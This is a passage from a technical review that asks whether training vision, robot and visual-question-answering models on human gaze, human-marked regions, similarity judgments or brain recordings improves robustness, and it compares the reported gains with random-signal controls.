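Gaze helped in the changed scenes, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference because each figure comes from 900 attempts. But both policies lost about 16 points when the scene changed. If the ordinary policy had been relying on shortcuts that gaze removes, it should have lost more than the gaze policy.

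GazeAct also includes a LIBERO-Spatial experiment, in which success rose from 57.9% to 69.6% and improved for all ten bowl positions. Pani and colleagues describe this as transfer to simulation, but they collected new gaze data in the simulator and trained on it. The experiment therefore shows that the method works in a second setting, but it did not test whether a policy trained in one setting works in another.

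The baselines also differ widely, which is a reason for caution. After 30,000 training steps, the ordinary policy in this experiment succeeded 57.9% of the time, while Pani and Yang's, which was built on a different model, reached 85.9% on the same benchmark. That 28-point difference is more than twice as large as either gain from gaze.

### Drawing the gaze on the image

The same research group in Hong Kong produced *Gaze-VLM*, the robot study with predicted gaze, and GazeAct. In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) independently tested the gaze loss and compared it with a drawn cue. They recorded 1,200 demonstrations of six two-handed tasks while a virtual-reality headset tracked the operator's eye movements. The drawn cue was a crosshair placed on the robot's camera image wherever the operator had looked. At test time, a small network predicted the crosshair's position from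 the last few frames and the instruction.

| Task | No gaze | Gaze loss | Drawn cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 38% | 60% | 72% |
| Stack cubes in order | 30% | 44% | 52% |
| Clear a table | 16% | 8% | 44% |
| Fold a towel | 42% | 20% | 44% |
| Put a paper roll on a spindle | 18% | 44% | 72% |
| Catch a rolling ball | 14% | 24% | 52% |
| Average | 26.3% | 33.3% | 56.0% |

The loss alone helped on four tasks and hurt on the two longest, where success roughly halved. These results may understate the loss's benefit, because Zhou and colleagues kept the weight λ that Pani and Yang had chosen for a different robot and dataset. The method is sensitive to this weight. In GazeAct, a weight ten times larger than the best one eliminated the gain.

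To measure how much the crosshair helps at test time, Zhou and colleagues removed it from the bowl-stacking policy's input. Success fell from 72% to 58%, close to the 60% for the loss alone and well above the 38% without gaze. This suggests that training with gaze improved the policy even when the crosshair was absent, and that seeing the crosshair at test time helped further. However, each figure comes from 50 attempts, so the 14-point drop could be chance. The policy had also never trained on images without a crosshair, so the unfamiliar input might have caused some of the drop.

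As a control in the ball-catching task, a policy was trained with a crosshair in random positions. It succeeded in 10% of attempts, about the same as with no cue, so drawing something on the image doesn't help by itself. None of the six tasks tested a new kind of scene. The researchers varied the objects' positions, but they say their results don't establish that the method works for new tasks or substantially different visual surroundings.

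Drawing the gaze map on the input frames isn't always better than training with an attention loss. In *Gaze-VLM*, drawing the map gave a score of 0.687, compared with 0.751 for the attention loss. That experiment had no network designed to predict gaze at test time, which may explain the difference.

### Which tasks gain, and why

The studies differ a good deal in how hard their tests were and in how they checked that the human content mattered.

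| Study | Human data | Was the test a real shift? | Control for the human content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues | 472,946 painted maps from 1,235 players | No | Boxes around objects |
| van Dyck and colleagues | Gaze of 48 people, 360 training images | No | Blurring the opposite parts |
| Knights | Salicon maps | Yes, distorted images and unusual surroundings | Shuffled maps |
| *Gaze-VLM* | 33 hours of video, 80 people | Yes, a different video dataset | None with random gaze |
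| Pani and Yang | Predicted gaze | Partly, changes to lighting, cameras and wording | An even target and a different gaze predictor |
| Pani and colleagues | 12,000 demonstrations, 20 operators | Yes, moved objects and new distractors | Even, central and predicted targets |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1,200 demonstrations | No | Random crosshair, on one task |

No study that found a gain from training with a gaze loss compared it with training on shuffled gaze. That kind of check undermined the early results on answering questions about pictures. Only Knights trained on shuffled human maps, and accuracy didn't improve in that study.

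We can learn a little from GazeAct's controls. On six tasks, the ordinary policy succeeded 59.5% of the time and the one trained on real gaze 73.5%. A policy trained to spread its attention evenly over the image succeeded only 49.5% of the time, which is worse than the ordinary policy, so beating it proves little. The policy trained on predicted gaze is a more informative comparison. It succeeded 67.2% of the time, achieving more than half of the gain from real gaze without any recordings of the robot's operators.

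Guiding where a model looks helps most in tasks where a person is about to act. A gaze loss improved robot policies and models that predict actions in first-person video by roughly 5 to 12 points on average, while the two experiments that used Salicon maps or eye tracking to improve object recognition found no benefit. *Gaze-VLM* shows the same pattern within one study. Gaze training raised the score for describing an activity by 5 to 7 points when the model saw three seconds of video, but by only about 1 point when it saw a single image.

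Small datasets might explain this. The robot policies learned each task from a few hundred demonstrations at most, so a hint about where to look could help a lot. But in Pani and Yang's simulations, the advantage from gaze grew with training, from an average of 4.5 points after 10,000 steps to 8.8 after 30,000. It should have shrunk if gaze only helped the policy learn faster. Linsley and colleagues also found a benefit when they trained on all of ImageNet with human maps for only some of the images. Neither result settles whether small datasets are the explanation, because training for longer on the same demonstrations doesn't add new ones, and none of the robot studies varied the number of demonstrations.

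Another possible explanation is that gaze helps when a task depends on finding a small or precise target. This fits Zhou and colleagues' results fairly well, since the drawn cue added 54 points for fitting a paper roll onto a spindle and only 2 for folding a towel. It also fits *Gaze-VLM*, where gaze helped less when the model only had to describe the next action coarsely. GazeAct's results fit less well. Placing a cup on a plate gained 25 points, while hitting a nail with a hammer gained 3 and placing a test tube on a stand gained 4, although the last two tasks both need precision.

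The ball-catching experiment suggests that a cue's timing matters as well as its precision. Zhou and colleagues trained one policy with a crosshair that marked the ball's current position. The crosshair was on the ball in about 95% of the frames they checked, but the policy caught the ball in only 12% of attempts, no more often than without a cue. A crosshair that marked where the ball would be about half a second later raised the catch rate to 38%, and predicted human gaze raised it to 52%. The operators had looked near the point of interception almost a second before they began to move the robot's arm. Their gaze therefore gave the policy information about where to go next, which the current image doesn't show directly.

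Neither a photograph of a single object nor an X-ray contains such information about the future, so the robot results are weak evidence about medical imaging. Training on a radiologist's gaze might help for a different reason. A radiologist looking for pneumonia has no need to study the metal token that shows which hospital took the scan, so the training could discourage a model from using the token. None of these studies trained a model on gaze from one hospital and measured its accuracy at another, which would test this idea.

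## Do the gains come from the human signal or from the extra training pressure?

Researchers in visual question answering (VQA) have run the random-signal control that most of the gaze studies lack. A VQA model gets a picture and a question about it, such as "What color are the bananas?", and picks an answer from a long list. In 2019, two methods that trained such models on human marks raised accuracy on a hard out-of-distribution (OOD) test by at least 7 points. Shrestha and colleagues got similar gains when they used random marks with the same two methods. Researchers have since disputed how far that result extends to other methods and tests.

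### A test with the usual answers changed

In visual question answering (VQA), a model can often guess the answer from the wording of the question. In the most popular VQA dataset, about 40% of the questions that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis". In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) found that a model given only the questions scored 43.0% on an ordinary test, while the best model also given the pictures scored 59.7%.

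They built a harder test called VQA-CP, for "changing priors", by reorganizing the existing data. They grouped questions that share their opening words and answer, so "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go together if both answers are "white". They then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. In the first version of VQA-CP, "tennis" is the most common answer to "what sport" in training, and "skiing" is the most common in the test. Both sets have the same kind of pictures, and nearly all the words and answers in the test also occur in training.

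On VQA-CP, the best model fell from 59.7% to 36.3%, and the question-only model fell to 16.0%. A rule that always gives the most common training answer for each type of question fell from 32.1% to 8.8%, and it would have scored zero if the people who supplied the answers had never disagreed. The most common training answer is therefore almost always wrong on VQA-CP, and a model can gain just by giving it less often.

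### HINT and SCR

Both 2019 methods add a loss to UpDn, a model that answers questions about pictures. A separate network first finds a few dozen regions in the picture, mostly objects, and represents each one as a list of numbers. UpDn then gives each region an attention weight that depends on the question and answers from the weighted mixture.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used maps from an earlier study in which people saw a blurred picture and sharpened the parts they needed to answer a question. The maps covered about 6% of the dataset. Each region gets a human importance score

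s = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

where E_in is the average strength of the human map inside the region and E_out is the average outside it. The model's score for the same region is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's numbers, added up. The human and model scores have different scales, so HINT compares only their order. For every pair of regions that the model ranks the wrong way round, the loss adds the gap between the model's two scores.

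Suppose people rate the importance of the bananas at 0.9, a sign at 0.4 and a table at 0.2, while the model scores them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The model wrongly ranks the sign above the bananas (a gap of 0.2) and the table above the bananas (a gap of 0.1), so the loss is 0.3. The loss falls to zero once the model scores the bananas highest and the table lowest.

HINT raised accuracy on the second version of VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied the same ranking loss to the attention weights, accuracy stayed at 39.4%. They say this is because attention weights come before the layers that choose the answer, and those layers can ignore the picture even when attention is on the right regions. To check, they hid regions one at a time and measured how much the model's answer score changed. The gradients had a rank correlation of 0.48 with these changes, compared with 0.10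 for the attention weights.

In *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Wu and Mooney (2019) noticed that a model can use the right region and still give the wrong answer. Asked what a man is eating, UpDn answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, even though the banana influenced this answer more than any other region did. Their method, SCR, first makes the correct answer depend more on at least one marked object than on any unmarked one. It then penalizes sensitivity to that same object in the wrong answers that the model scores above the correct one.

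SCR reached 49.5% with marks derived from people's written explanations and 49.1% with the maps that HINT used. Wu and Mooney also tried marking the objects mentioned in the question or answer, which takes no human annotation beyond the ordinary training data, and got 48.5%. So most of SCR's gain didn't require the extra human annotation.

### Random marks work as well

Shrestha and colleagues retrained both methods with human marks, irrelevant marks (one minus the human score, so that unimportant regions became important) and random marks. The figures below average five runs. VQA v2 is the ordinary dataset, in which the usual answers are the same in training and testing.

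| Added training signal | VQA-CP, training | VQA-CP, test | VQA v2, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human marks | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant marks | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random marks | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| SCR, human marks | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, irrelevant marks | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| SCR, random marks | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
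| All answers pushed toward zero | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

Drawing new random marks on every pass through the data made no difference either. All the versions lost accuracy on their training questions and on the ordinary test, which is what the regularization view predicts. (Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a slight gain on the ordinary test. Shrestha and colleagues attribute it to further training on the whole dataset, including the pictures without maps.)

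The last row of the table comes from a regularizer that uses no marks at all:

L = BCE(p, a) + λ · BCE(p, 0)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard measure of how far a predicted probability p is from its target. The loss's first term pulls p toward the right value a, and its second term pulls p toward zero for every answer, right or wrong. Shrestha and colleagues applied the loss to 1% of the training data and did about as well as the methods that used human marks.

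They suggest that the extra pressure makes the model forget which answers were common in training. This fits the results, but the formula doesn't explain why it would happen. The loss is smallest at p = a/(1 + λ), so setting λ = 1 halves the ideal score of every answer, and the same answer still has the highest score. The gain must therefore come from how a short period of further training disturbs the network, and the experiments don't show how that works.

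Nearly all of HINT's gain came from answering "no" less often. "No" is more common than "yes" in VQA-CP's training set but less common in its test set. UpDn got only 41.1% on yes/no questions, while HINT got 65.2% with human marks and 66.9% with random ones. On the large category that excludes yes/no and number questions, UpDn scored 47.2%, and HINT scored 47.5% with human marks and 46.9% with random ones.

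For SCR, human and random marks tied in overall accuracy because two differences cancelled out. Random marks did better on yes/no questions (74.7% against 70.3%) and worse on the large remaining category (45.1% against 48.0%). The human marks may have helped a little where the model had to identify something specific in the image, although the gain over plain UpDn was under one point. Shrestha and colleagues tested statistical significance only for overall accuracy.

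The human marks also slightly changed what the models relied on. HINT with human marks did better than the control versions at basing correct answers on relevant regions. Even so, only 30% of its correct answers relied most on one of the three regions that people found most relevant. For SCR, the figure was 20%.

VQA-CP is part of the problem. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes it as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. Researchers knew exactly how the answers changed between training and testing, and they designed almost all published methods to do well on that change.

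### A method that needs the right marks

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) introduced a method that does better than ordinary training when the marked regions are right and worse when they are random. For the question "What color is the cube?", the marked region would be the cube. The method adds four objectives to the usual loss.

*Sufficiency* trains the model to answer correctly when given only the cube. *Uncertainty* trains it to assign equal probability to all possible answers when given everything except the cube. *Invariance* penalizes it for giving weight to the other objects, much like the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. *Alignment* rewards importance scores that resemble the marks. To hide an object, Ying and colleagues replace the numbers that describe it with a row of −1s.

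They also made the answers differ less between training and test. VQA-CP puts a whole group of questions on one side of the split, while they put 80% on one side and 20% on the other, so a common training answer is sometimes right in the test. On the dataset derived from VQA, they left out the yes/no and number questions, as *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* had recommended.

| Test | No marks | Random hiding | VisFIS | VisFIS, random marks |
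|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI, in-distribution | 71.4% | 71.7% | 72.8% | 69.7% |
| CLEVR-XAI, OOD | 36.8% | 39.1% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| GQA, in-distribution | 51.8% | 51.6% | 54.8% | 49.8% |
| GQA, OOD | 31.8% | 31.7% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| VQA-HAT, in-distribution | 37.5% | 38.0% | 38.8% | 37.2% |
| VQA-HAT, OOD | 28.8% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS gained 7 points out-of-distribution and about 1.5 in-distribution. On VQA-HAT, the out-of-distribution gain was about twice the in-distribution gain, and on GQA the two were equal. Protection from shortcuts should produce a larger gain out-of-distribution, as on CLEVR-XAI, but the gaze studies mostly didn't find this pattern.

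Random marks harmed the model, so the comparison with them is less informative than it looks. Ying and colleagues traced most of the harm to the sufficiency objective by giving random marks to one objective at a time on CLEVR-XAI. OOD accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% with random marks for sufficiency, to 39.6% for alignment, and to 41.9% for uncertainty. The large drop for sufficiency isn't surprising, since the model then has to name the cube's color in pictures where the cube is often missing, and the same objects stay hidden throughout training.

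Random marks for invariance gave 44.2%, slightly better than the correct ones. So within one system, some of the objectives needed accurate marks and another worked as well without them. (The other three objectives were still receiving the correct marks in that experiment, so the model had the information anyway.)

Random hiding, shown in its own column, is a fairer control than random marks. It hides a new random selection of objects each time, so it doesn't keep training the model to treat the same wrong objects as important. It needs no annotations, and on CLEVR-XAI it gained 2.3 points OOD, about a third of VisFIS's gain. The remaining 4.7 points of VisFIS's gain are better evidence that the content of the marks matters than the 10-point gap between correct and random marks.

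Ying and colleagues also ran their own versions of HINT and SCR on the three datasets. Neither did significantly better than the controls without marks, which supports Shrestha and colleagues' conclusion about the two methods.

The VisFIS results have two other limits. With LXMERT, a larger model that had already trained on other pictures and text, the OOD gain on CLEVR-XAI shrank from 7 points to about 1. Also, only VQA-HAT uses maps of what individual people chose to look at, and the gain there was 2.5 points. The CLEVR-XAI marks come from the program that generated its scenes, and the GQA marks come from the program that generated its questions, combined with existing labels for the objects in the photographs. The largest gain is therefore evidence for telling a model which objects are relevant, but it is little evidence about whether a model should look at a picture the way a person does.

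### Resembling a person and relying on the right thing

Resemblance to human importance scores, which Selvaraju and colleagues expected to improve models, does not seem to fully explain the gains. If it did, the models with the most plausible explanations should be the most accurate, but across Ying and colleagues' models on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. VisFIS was the most accurate version they compared, yet its plausibility score was 22.7, below the 28.8 of the model trained without marks.

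They then sorted about four million individual predictions by how faithful the explanation was. To measure faithfulness, they checked whether the model stayed confident in its answer when they kept only the regions the explanation ranked highest, and whether its confidence dropped when they removed those regions. Among highly faithful explanations, the answer was right about 90% of the time when the explanation matched the human marks as closely as possible, and about 12.5% of the time when it matched them as little as possible. For unfaithful explanations, how well they matched the marks had essentially no relationship with accuracy.

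A match between the model's explanation and human marks is informative when the explanation describes what the model used. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a correlation. Some questions may be easy enough that the model both finds the relevant object and answers correctly.

Ying and colleagues tested whether measuring a model's use of the right evidence helps predict its OOD accuracy, as it should if using that evidence makes a model robust. Their three "right-for-the-right-reason" metrics were accuracy with only the relevant objects visible, confidence with only irrelevant objects visible, and the stability of answers when irrelevant objects changed. Across a large set of models, in-distribution accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with OOD accuracy. Combining it with the three metrics gave 0.85, and the best metric alone, accuracy with only the relevant objects, gave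 0.33. For these models, checking the evidence they use apparently can't replace an OOD test.

### Passing the test without looking

These results would make more sense if the OOD tests didn't require a model to look at the right region. Reich and Schultz (2024) checked this directly in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*. They start from the idea that a correct answer should require both relying on the relevant part of the picture (good grounding) and reasoning correctly about it. On a test that excludes shortcuts, hardly any correct answers should then come with bad grounding.

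One of the tests they examined was GQA-CP-large, a bigger version of Ying and colleagues' GQA test. UpDn answered 44.60% of the OOD questions correctly, 14.94% with good grounding and 29.66% with bad grounding. About two thirds of its correct answers had bad grounding, compared with 71% on the in-distribution questions, so changing the answer frequencies removed only a few of the shortcuts. LXMERT, a more accurate model, also had bad grounding for about two thirds of its correct OOD answers.

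On such a test, better grounding can have little effect on accuracy, which can also improve for unrelated reasons. This weakens both the positive result and the negative one. Shrestha and colleagues showed that models could do well on VQA-CP without human marks, but the marks might matter on a test that required looking at the right region.

Reich and Schultz built a test that comes closer to requiring good grounding. They took questions whose answer is an object in the picture, such as a cat, and changed that object into others of the same kind, such as a dog or a bird, without changing the question. These changes are easy to make because the models receive each picture as a list of objects with names, attributes and positions. The model UpDn scored 40.1% on the original questions and 16.3% on the changed ones, and correct answers with bad grounding made up only 3.7 of those 16.3 points.

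They then retrained UpDn on inputs they had corrected so that the objects relevant to each question were always present and accurately described. Accuracy rose to 64.4% on the changed questions but barely changed on the original ones (41.7%). The training answers had the same frequencies as before, so a weaker preference for common answers can't explain the gain. This supports their earlier argument that faulty inputs had kept grounding methods from working.

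This effect is much larger than any achieved by a loss on human marks in these studies, and the training added no loss on where the model should look. It may not carry over to models that work from pixels, because recognising a dog is much harder than receiving the word "dog" in the input.

### Chest X-rays

Viviano and colleagues tested marks on the kind of shortcut that worries doctors. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from two collections, one Spanish and one American. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from the Spanish collection and 90% of the healthy ones from the American. They reversed these proportions in the test. An ordinary network scored an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 when the disease was equally common in both collections.

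They made a similar dataset for pneumonia, in which the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. On this dataset, an ordinary network scored 0.20, far worse than guessing.

The marks for pneumonia were boxes around the affected areas. For the enlarged heart, they used a circle that left out the edges of the image, because differences between the collections show up around the shoulders. The table gives the AUC on the reversed test data. It also gives the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the marks and the network's attribution map, which scores how much each part of the image influenced the output. (These maps use input gradients.)

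| Training method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the marks shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Similar hidden representations with and without shuffling | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Second network tries to detect shuffling | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty (GradMask) | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
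| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Marks clearly could help. The best method raised the pneumonia score from 0.20 to 0.68, close to the 0.76 that an ordinary network reached without the shortcut. But that method's attribution maps overlapped with the marks slightly less than the ordinary network's did. GradMask's maps had the best overlap for pneumonia, yet it did no better than guessing. Networks with better attribution generalized better on synthetic images of crosses, but this relationship disappeared on the X-rays.

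Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a pattern from inside the marked area and then respond to similar patterns elsewhere in a new image. A person's marks also show only where the evidence is, so they don't exclude a shortcut that is present both inside and outside the marked area, for instance when one hospital's images have a different texture throughout.

Using the marks hurt performance when there was no shortcut to remove. When the disease and the angle of the X-ray were unrelated, the ordinary pneumonia network scored 0.76, and the method that had done best under the shift scored 0.60. A hospital would need to know that its training data contained a shortcut before choosing that method.

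Their main comparisons don't include random marks. For pneumonia, a general loss of confidence seems an unlikely explanation, because it would pull an AUC of 0.20 toward 0.50, and two of the methods scored well above 0.50. For the enlarged heart, regularization could still explain the gains, which were 0.07 at most and varied a good deal between runs.

### Reading a random-signal control

When random marks improve accuracy as much as human ones, the gain doesn't depend on what the human marks contain, at least for that method on that test. The human marks may still have changed what the model relies on, as they did with HINT, and they might have helped with better inputs or a stricter test.

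When human marks outperform random marks, the size of the gap depends on how much the random marks hurt the model. Random marks can make a model perform worse than ordinary training would, as they did with VisFIS, so the human version also has to beat a good method that uses no marks. The weight λ can also distort the comparison. If researchers tune it for the human marks and reuse it for the random ones, the random version may do badly only because its loss is weighted too heavily.

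The choice of control also matters, because shuffling human maps between images preserves whatever the maps have in common, such as a tendency to look near the center. In Knights's experiment, a vision transformer's attention favored living things over objects by 0.021 before training, 0.025 after training on shuffled maps and 0.029 after training on matching ones. The shuffled maps therefore produced half as much change toward human-like attention as the matching ones. A shuffled control, which Sarch and colleagues also use for gaze, tests whether it matters that each map matches its image, but it can't show whether the tendencies the maps share are useful.

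The human signal can also contain generic parts. In the GazeAct robot data from Pani and colleagues, the operator sees one camera view at a time, and software estimates where the same gaze point falls in the other views. When it can't do this reliably, it uses a target at the center of the image. Some of the "real gaze" data is therefore the same as one of the study's artificial controls, which could make the benefit of gaze look smaller than it is.

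Random controls are still not routine in 2026, and recent results are modest. *CAMAL* (2026), which trains attention to match the outlines of relevant objects, made attention more accurate and more faithful. Generalization improved or stayed about the same, and the gains in task performance were small and depended on the setting.

Even if human marks clearly beat random ones, that doesn't show that the signal has to be human, because random marks are both non-human and wrong. Separating the two would require comparing human marks with accurate marks that don't come from people, such as the ones a program supplies for CLEVR-XAI, on the same images. Wu and Mooney's automatic marks scored within a point of the human ones, but this was on VQA-CP, where random marks would have done as well. None of these studies compares human, machine-made and random marks with ordinary training on a test that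 requires the model to use the right region.

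## Does matching human similarity judgments or brain activity make vision models more robust?

A loss on gaze or marked regions affects which parts of a picture a network uses, but doesn't determine how the network represents those parts. Some researchers supervise the representations directly by training them to have the same structure as human similarity judgments or recordings from an animal's brain. Vision models trained this way have become more accurate on several kinds of altered or unfamiliar images, but similar training without the human or brain data has often produced much of the same gain.

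### The odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. If the pictures show a lizard, a dog and a fern, someone who picks the fern implicitly judges the lizard and the dog to be the most similar pair. THINGS, a public collection of these judgments, contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects.

A network represents each picture as a list of numbers. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a similarity score S for the two pictures. The three scores then become probabilities:

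P(lizard and dog are most alike) = e^S(lizard, dog) / (e^S(lizard, dog) + e^S(lizard, fern) + e^S(dog, fern))

Suppose the numbers are as follows.

| Pair | Network's score | Network's probability | Human probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and fern | 2 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Lizard and dog | 1 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Dog and fern | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

This network would pick the dog as the odd one out. Real networks can make similar mistakes. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard vision transformer that represented lizards much like some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colors or backgrounds.

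The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human probabilities and the network's, which is 0.77 here. If training changes the scores to 1, 3 and 1, the loss falls almost to zero. To reach those scores, the network has to move the lizard and the dog closer together relative to the fern. The loss doesn't specify which features should make them similar, so it constrains the network less than a mark on the picture does.

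### Ten million simulated answers

The THINGS similarity judgments cover pictures of only 1,854 objects, which is too few to retrain a large network safely. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned two models directly on those judgments, the models nearly always got worse at classifying ImageNet photographs from one example per class.

They therefore built a teacher model to predict people's answers. They started with SigLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, and used the odd-one-out loss to learn a single linear transformation of its representations. A penalty kept this transformation close to a simple rescaling, to preserve finer distinctions such as those between dog breeds. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing gives 33.3%, and the practical limit is about 66.7% because people disagree with one another.

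The teacher then answered ten million odd-one-out questions about ImageNet photographs. For each question, the researchers took two photographs from one cluster of similar images and a third from another cluster. Other vision models, the students, learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

The students became very human-like by this measure. On new questions about broadly different categories, they agreed with the majority of people 66% to 69% of the time, compared with 61.9% for one person agreeing with the majority of the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model without this training, reached 61.3%, so a model can get fairly close without it. When *Nature* published the work in November 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that the method improves robustness and generalization.

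To test this, the researchers froze each student and trained only a simple classifier on top of its representations. With one labeled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Every student also improved on all four BREEDS tests, in which a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles.

On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, the average gain was 5.6 points. The gains were smaller on images with noise or blur (1.8 points) and on drawings and sculptures (1.4 points), and the SigLIP students got slightly worse on both. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, gained almost nothing on these ImageNet variants and sometimes lost accuracy.

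That last result fits Sutton's argument, which implies that human data should help less as models improve. But among three transformers trained only on ImageNet, the largest gained the most from alignment. Its accuracy with ten examples per class rose by 8.3 points, compared with 2.4 for the smallest.

The BREEDS result is also less of a test of unfamiliar data than it seems, because BREEDS and the ten million questions both take their categories from ImageNet. During alignment, the students had therefore already been trained on images of both poodles and Dalmatians, and on the teacher's judgments of how similar they were. Only the simple classifier on top had not been trained on poodles.

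### The same training without human answers

A student model could improve just by learning from a stronger model, whether or not that model was trained on human judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure with the original SigLIP as the teacher and without the THINGS data.

Most of the gain in one-shot classification remained when the teacher was not aligned with human judgments. Students of the human-aligned teacher did better than students of the unaligned one in 80 of 110 comparisons, a statistically significant advantage, but the differences were much smaller than the improvement over the original models. Most of the benefit therefore came from the teacher itself and the method of learning from it, with a smaller contribution from the human judgments.

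Yet the human data had a large effect on the representations. The largest ImageNet transformer agreed with people on 34.8% of the THINGS questions before this training, 49.3% after learning from the unaligned teacher and 60.8% after learning from the aligned one. In a smaller transformer, learning from the unaligned teacher even pushed pictures of the same kind of object apart, perhaps because of superficial differences such as color versus black and white. When 49 people rated pairs of pictures on which the two versions of this transformer disagreed most, their ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the aligned version's similarities and −0.12 with the unaligned version's.

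A large move toward human-like representations brought only a small improvement in accuracy. The result was similar in visual question answering, where human marks changed what a model relied on but did not make it more accurate than controls such as random marks.

The comparison between teachers covers one-shot classification, so it doesn't show how much of the gain on BREEDS and ImageNet-A depends on human judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues see indirect evidence that the human part of the data matters more on these tests. On one BREEDS test, a few students did better than the teacher, and the teacher improved after training on its own answers. Another possibility is that the choice of questions matters. In their one-shot tests, questions built from random photographs worked much worse than questions built from clusters, while choosing photographs by ImageNet's class labels worked as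 well as choosing them by cluster.

### Good models that don't resemble people

If human-like representations protect a model from shortcuts, more human-like models should generalize better. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 existing vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments and found that more human-like models did not always generalize better. The table shows average accuracy for groups of five models, chosen by how well their similarity scores correlated with people's.

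| Test images | Most aligned | Nearest the average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (misleading photographs) | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys, statues) | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The most human-like models did best, but the least human-like ones clearly beat those in the middle. Performance at learning a new category from a few examples followed the same U-shape. BEiT models, for instance, had very low alignment with humans and learned well from few examples.

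Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted a U-shape from information theory. Suppose a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is it closer to the cat than to the car?" The student's own representation disagrees with the teacher's on a fraction ε of these questions. Each answer then carries this much useful information, in bits:

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

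The number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C. If the two disagree on 10% of questions, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as with perfect agreement. At 30% it needs 8.4 times as many, and at 50% the answers are useless. At 90% it again needs about 1.9 times as many, because a student who is nearly always wrong can reverse every answer.

This probably doesn't explain the real models. A model whose representations are unrelated to human ones would disagree with people on about half of the questions, which puts it at the bottom of the U. To perform well at the low end, a model would have to consistently give the opposite answers to people, and it is hard to see why BEiT would. The statistical test also centers the U on the average model instead of on 50% disagreement.

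The relationship is also weak. After adjusting for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the correlations between a model's accuracy on these three tests and its squared distance from average alignment ranged from 0.11 to 0.24. Other factors could cause both alignment and good performance. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet and learning from another model each tended to raise both.

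Human-like processing may protect models against shortcuts, but these results mean it is at most one way to make them robust. They don't show that a partial move toward human representations is harmful, even though it could take a model from the low end into the middle, because the study didn't retrain any model to be more aligned. The experiment with two teachers suggests that a partial move can help. Training with the unaligned teacher left the largest ImageNet transformer partway between its original agreement with people and the aligned version's, and across the models as a whole, such training produced most of the one-shot gain.

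Sucholutsky and Griffiths also limit the claim to tasks that people do well. They argue that for a problem such as protein folding, a model's representations should match the physics.

### Recordings from the visual cortex

Researchers are interested in brain recordings mainly because of adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Most of these images don't fool people, so they might not fool a network that represents images as a brain does.

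Li, Brendel and Tolias (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, tried this with recordings from the visual cortex of mice. Since neurons respond a little differently each time, they first trained a separate model to predict the responses and used its cleaner output. They then added a term to the loss on answers:

L = L_task + α · Σ (arctanh S_network − arctanh S_brain)²

Here S is the similarity between two images' representations, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the sum runs over pairs of images. The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale, so a mismatch between 0.8 and 0.9 adds about 14 times as much to the sum as one between 0 and 0.1. The networks kept their accuracy on ordinary images, did substantially better than the control networks on noisy ones, and resisted adversarial attacks better.

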